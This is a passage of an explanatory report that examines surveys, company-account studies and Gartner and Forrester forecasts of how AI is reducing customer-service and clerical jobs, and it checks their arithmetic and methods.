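The main reason is that this average counts every firm equally, whatever its size. In a group of 100 firms, if the 21 that made cuts have 1,000 service workers each and the other 79 have 100 each, total employment falls by 12%. If the sizes are reversed, it falls by 0.4%. The firms that made no AI cuts may also have hired people, or cut jobs for other reasons. A firm that buys fewer hours from an outsourcing provider, as Klarna did, may not count that as cutting its own staff.

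### What finance chiefs expect

In late 2025, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues asked 734 American finance chiefs and other senior financial executives about AI's effects on their whole company for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026). Companies with at least 500 workers expected AI to reduce their employment by 0.7% on average in 2026, while smaller companies expected a tiny increase. After weighting the answers to match the American economy, the researchers estimated a loss of about 502,000 jobs, or less than 0.4% of all employment, with a margin of error from about 262,000 to 741,000.

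These averages are rough because the executives chose from ranges, such as a decrease of 1% to 5%, and the researchers used the middle of each range. For example, an average decrease of 0.7% would result if 23% of large companies chose that range and the rest expected no change. The true average would be about 0.2% if those companies all meant 1%, and about 1.2% if they all meant 5%.

The executives also expected the share of their employees who do routine clerical work to fall by more than two percentage points by 2028, mostly at large companies. If 300 of a company's 1,000 employees do such work and total employment stays the same, a two-point fall removes 20 of the 300 jobs. The share can also fall if the company hires more engineers, and the executives expected some growth in skilled technical jobs.

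The clerical category includes work such as data entry and accounting, so these figures don't show what the executives expect for service workers. However, the executives also described in their own words which work AI would replace and which it would improve. They mentioned replacement twice as often as improvement for office and administrative support, which includes customer service, but mentioned improvement more often for the other large occupational groups. Half of the companies said AI would not replace any roles.

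### Companies that tell investors about AI

Researchers can also avoid relying on managers' estimates by looking at companies' accounts after AI adoption. *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes* (Rice and Guerrini, 2026) does this for listed companies around the world from 2010 to 2025. Rice, of the Central Bank of Ireland, and Guerrini, of the European Central Bank, presented the results in June 2026.

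The economists searched transcripts of earnings calls, in which managers discuss quarterly results with investors, for terms related to AI. A language model classified each passage by whether it showed the company using or investing in AI, or only talking about it. A company counted as an adopter once it had passages showing use or investment in two quarters in a row. Adopters tend to be larger than other companies, so the economists matched 1,296 of them with similar companies in the same sector that never adopted AI by this test. They compared the two groups' yearly growth before and after the release of ChatGPT.

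| Difference in adopters' yearly growth | Before ChatGPT | Since ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | −0.3 points, could be chance | −0.7 points |
| Revenue | −1.8 points | +0.7 points, could be chance |
| Revenue per employee | −1.4 points | +1.6 points, weakly significant |

After ChatGPT, an adopter with 10,000 employees would end a year with about 70 fewer people than a similar company without AI. Rice and Guerrini interpret the change as a sign that AI has started to replace labour. The change in revenue supports this interpretation fairly well, but the employment estimates for before and after ChatGPT differ by less than their margins of error, so the effect on jobs may not have changed. In an earlier draft, from March, Rice and Guerrini grouped companies by when each first mentioned using AI, and found that those that began in 2023 or later grew their workforce 1.7 percentage points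 a year more slowly. The size of the effect therefore depends a good deal on the method.

The method also treats very different uses of AI alike. It counted a passage about a pilot of a customer service bot at Max Financial Services as adoption, and it would have counted a company that had replaced its whole service desk the same way. Interest rates rose and technology companies slumped at about the same time as ChatGPT came out, and companies that were cutting costs for those reasons may have been especially keen to tell investors about AI.

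### Where the answers mislead

Managers can credit AI with cuts made for other reasons. Forrester's *AI And Automation Will Take 6% Of US Jobs By 2030* describes clients whose chief executives have told them to replace 20% of their staff with AI. When Forrester asks whether they have a mature AI application ready to do the work, nine times out of ten they don't. Gartner (2026) likewise said in February that economic conditions had influenced most recent cuts. If AI accounted for only half of the reductions that Gartner's respondents credited to it, the 3.5% average would fall to about 1.8%. Managers can also make the opposite error, blaming the budget for a hiring freeze that was possible because AI had absorbed the extra work.

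The surveys are also weak where they rely on firms' plans. By the summer of 2026, 20% of Gartner's respondents used forced reductions, while 31% in the earlier survey had made or planned layoffs. Some of the 31% may have dropped their plans, but others still had until March 2027 to carry them out, and the two surveys covered different samples.

Vendors also run surveys. Outsource Accelerator cites one by Intercom, in which 82% of senior leaders said they had invested in AI for customer service in the past year. If a vendor sends a questionnaire mainly to its own customers and contacts, it will reach too many firms that buy AI. Suppose 500 of 1,000 firms have invested, but the vendor's mailing list has 200 of those and only 50 of the others. The vendor would then report that 80% of firms had invested, even if everyone answered honestly. Gartner and Forrester also have a commercial interest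 in AI, since they advise companies on how to use it.

Survey answers about whether AI succeeded depend on what managers expected. According to *AI ROI falls short for customer service* (Gibson, 2026), only 4% of the leaders in Gartner's 2026 survey had achieved the return they expected from AI. The other 96% would include a manager who expected to halve costs and saved 20%, as well as one who lost money.

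### Forecasts that are already due

Gartner and Forrester also publish forecasts for specific years, which can be checked later. In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release, Gartner (2022) predicted that conversational AI would reduce call centres' labour costs by $80 billion in 2026. It estimated that the world had 17 million call-centre workers and expected AI to automate one in ten of their interactions by 2026, up from 1.6%.

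The forecast savings were ambitious for that amount of automation. For a tenth of the work to be worth $80 billion, the average worker would have to cost $47,000 a year. That is slightly more than the median American service worker earns, and many call-centre workers are in much poorer countries. Gartner also counted partial automation, such as collecting a caller's name and policy number before a worker answers, which it said could save up to a third of the worker's time.

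The forecast probably underestimated how many conversations AI would handle and overestimated how much money it would save. Klarna and Salesforce say that AI handles half or more of their chats or customer conversations, although nobody has measured the share worldwide. If employment fell by 5.3%, as in Revelio's count, about 900,000 of the 17 million jobs would disappear. At a generous $20,000 per job, that would save $18 billion a year. AI could have saved the other $62 billion of the forecast $80 billion only if firms would otherwise have hired millions more people.

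Forrester predicted that generative AI would displace 100,000 front-line workers at the largest outsourcing providers in 2025, according to Smart Customer Service's *Generative AI Will Displace 100000 Agents in 2025 Forrester Predicts*. The number is plausible, since a 2% yearly decline in the world's call-centre workforce would be about 300,000 jobs. The Philippine outsourcing industry grew that year, but this doesn't disprove the forecast, because a provider can move a displaced worker to another client without changing its headcount. Without a definition of "displaced", nobody can tell whether the forecast came true.

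### Dropped plans and rehired workers

In several forecasts, Gartner predicts that firms will change their minds. In June 2025, it predicted that by 2027 half of the organisations that expected to cut their service staff significantly would abandon those plans (Gartner, 2025). It cited a poll of 163 leaders, 95% of whom planned to keep some service workers. The poll is weak support for the forecast, because a firm that cuts its staff from 1,000 to 100 also keeps some workers.

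In February 2026, Gartner forecast that by 2027 half of the companies that attributed staff cuts to AI would rehire people for similar work under different job titles. Emily Potosky, a Gartner analyst, told HR Dive that firms that cut staff too fast will need people to deal with disrupted operations, damaged reputations and legal disputes.

In the 2026 survey, 7% of leaders had rehired people after earlier cuts and 11% planned to do so within 18 months. Some of the earlier cuts may have had causes other than AI, so at most a third of the 21% who had cut staff because of AI had already rehired. The forecast sets no minimum number of rehires, so a firm that cut 200 people and rehired five would count as support for it.

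In October 2026, Gartner (2026) forecast that 30% of the employees whom firms dismissed and replaced with AI would be rehired by 2029, unless organisations overhaul their workforce planning.

### Three dollars a resolution

In March 2025, Gartner (2025) predicted that by 2029 AI agents would resolve 80% of common customer service issues without a person and reduce operating costs by 30%. In January 2026, Gartner (2026) predicted that the cost of each resolution by generative AI would exceed $3 by 2030, more than many offshore workers cost per resolution. It expects data centres to become more expensive, AI vendors to end the subsidised prices they have used to grow, and harder requests to need more computing and more expensive staff.

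Each forecast can be right for some firms. Suppose AI resolves 80 of every 100 requests at $3 each and workers handle the rest. A firm that pays $6 a case for American workers would cut its costs from $600 to $360. A firm that pays $2.50 a case for offshore workers would raise its costs from $250 to $290, so it would save money by keeping the workers.

Prices don't yet support the forecast of $3. Intercom has charged 99 cents per resolution since 2023, and its price would have to triple in about four years to reach that. But a firm also pays to connect the AI to its systems and maintain it, on top of the vendor's price. Gartner (2026) expects more than half of service organisations to double their technology spending by 2028. Many could afford that. In 2022, Gartner put labour at up to 95% of a call centre's costs. If technology made up the other 5%, doubling it would add 5% to the total,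 and the centre could pay for it by cutting about one job in 19.

Gartner also expects that by 2028, new rules on access to a person will increase the number of contacts workers handle by 30%. In a firm where AI closes 60% of requests, this would raise workers' share of requests from 40% to 52%. Spain's new customer service law will be an early test of this forecast.

Gartner (2025) also made a much safer forecast, that none of the Fortune 500, the 500 largest companies in the United States, will have eliminated human customer service by 2028. The forecast would be wrong only if at least one of them had dismissed all its human service workers.

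### Half of all service jobs by 2030

Forrester's main forecast, in *AI Will Reshape Customer Service Jobs In Dramatic Ways*, is far more drastic, with AI eliminating 49% of current customer service jobs by 2030. Its analysts built staffing models from assumptions about containment rates and the number of staff a centre needs in each role. Nicastro, in *AI Will Eliminate Nearly Half of All Customer Service Jobs by 2030*, gives the figures for a large consumer call centre. The total includes a few other jobs.

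| Staff | Today | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front-line service workers | 1,000 | 600 | 200 |
| Supervisors, quality and scheduling managers | 160 | 104 | 63 |
| New jobs, such as building AI agents | 0 | 125 | 215 |
| All staff | 1,191 | 880 | 504 |

The model assumes that after five years AI handles 80% of requests without a person, which leaves 200 of the 1,000 front-line workers. That number is right only if the remaining requests take no longer than average and customers don't get in touch more often. If the remaining requests take one and a half times as long and contacts rise by 20%, the centre needs 360 front-line workers, and its total staff falls by 44% instead of 58%. If, in addition, AI handles only 60% of requests, the centre needs 720 front-line workers and its total staff falls by 14%.

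Some firms already report containment rates near Forrester's figure. AI resolves 90% of travellers' inquiries at Heathrow Airport, according to Nicastro, and handles 68% of inquiries at the finance app Rocket Money. Forrester expects less automation at firms that serve other businesses, because their cases are longer and have more exceptions.

The forecast for customer service is hard to fit with Forrester's forecast for the whole economy. Forrester expects AI and automation to eliminate 10.4 million American jobs by 2030, half of them because of generative AI. Forrester's *How AI Impacts The Customer Service Job Market* adds that 38% of the jobs lost to generative AI, or about 2 million, will be in office and administrative support. If 49% of America's 2.7 million customer service representatives lost their jobs, that would be 1.3 million jobs, or about two-thirds of the losses in office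 and administrative support. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that customer service will account for less than a fifth of the losses in that category.

Forrester itself warns that estimates of job losses are "all over the place" and that many call centres won't reach the projected rates of automation. Some handle requests where a mistake could break the law or endanger people, and others lack the written knowledge or the connections to other systems that AI needs.

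Customer service would have to shrink by about 15% a year to lose 49% of its jobs by 2030, compared with about 2% a year in Revelio's count of call centres. The decline could speed up, because AI agents have only recently become able to complete many requests. Forrester's two-year figures can be checked sooner, since they imply that a typical large call centre will have lost about a quarter of its staff by 2028.
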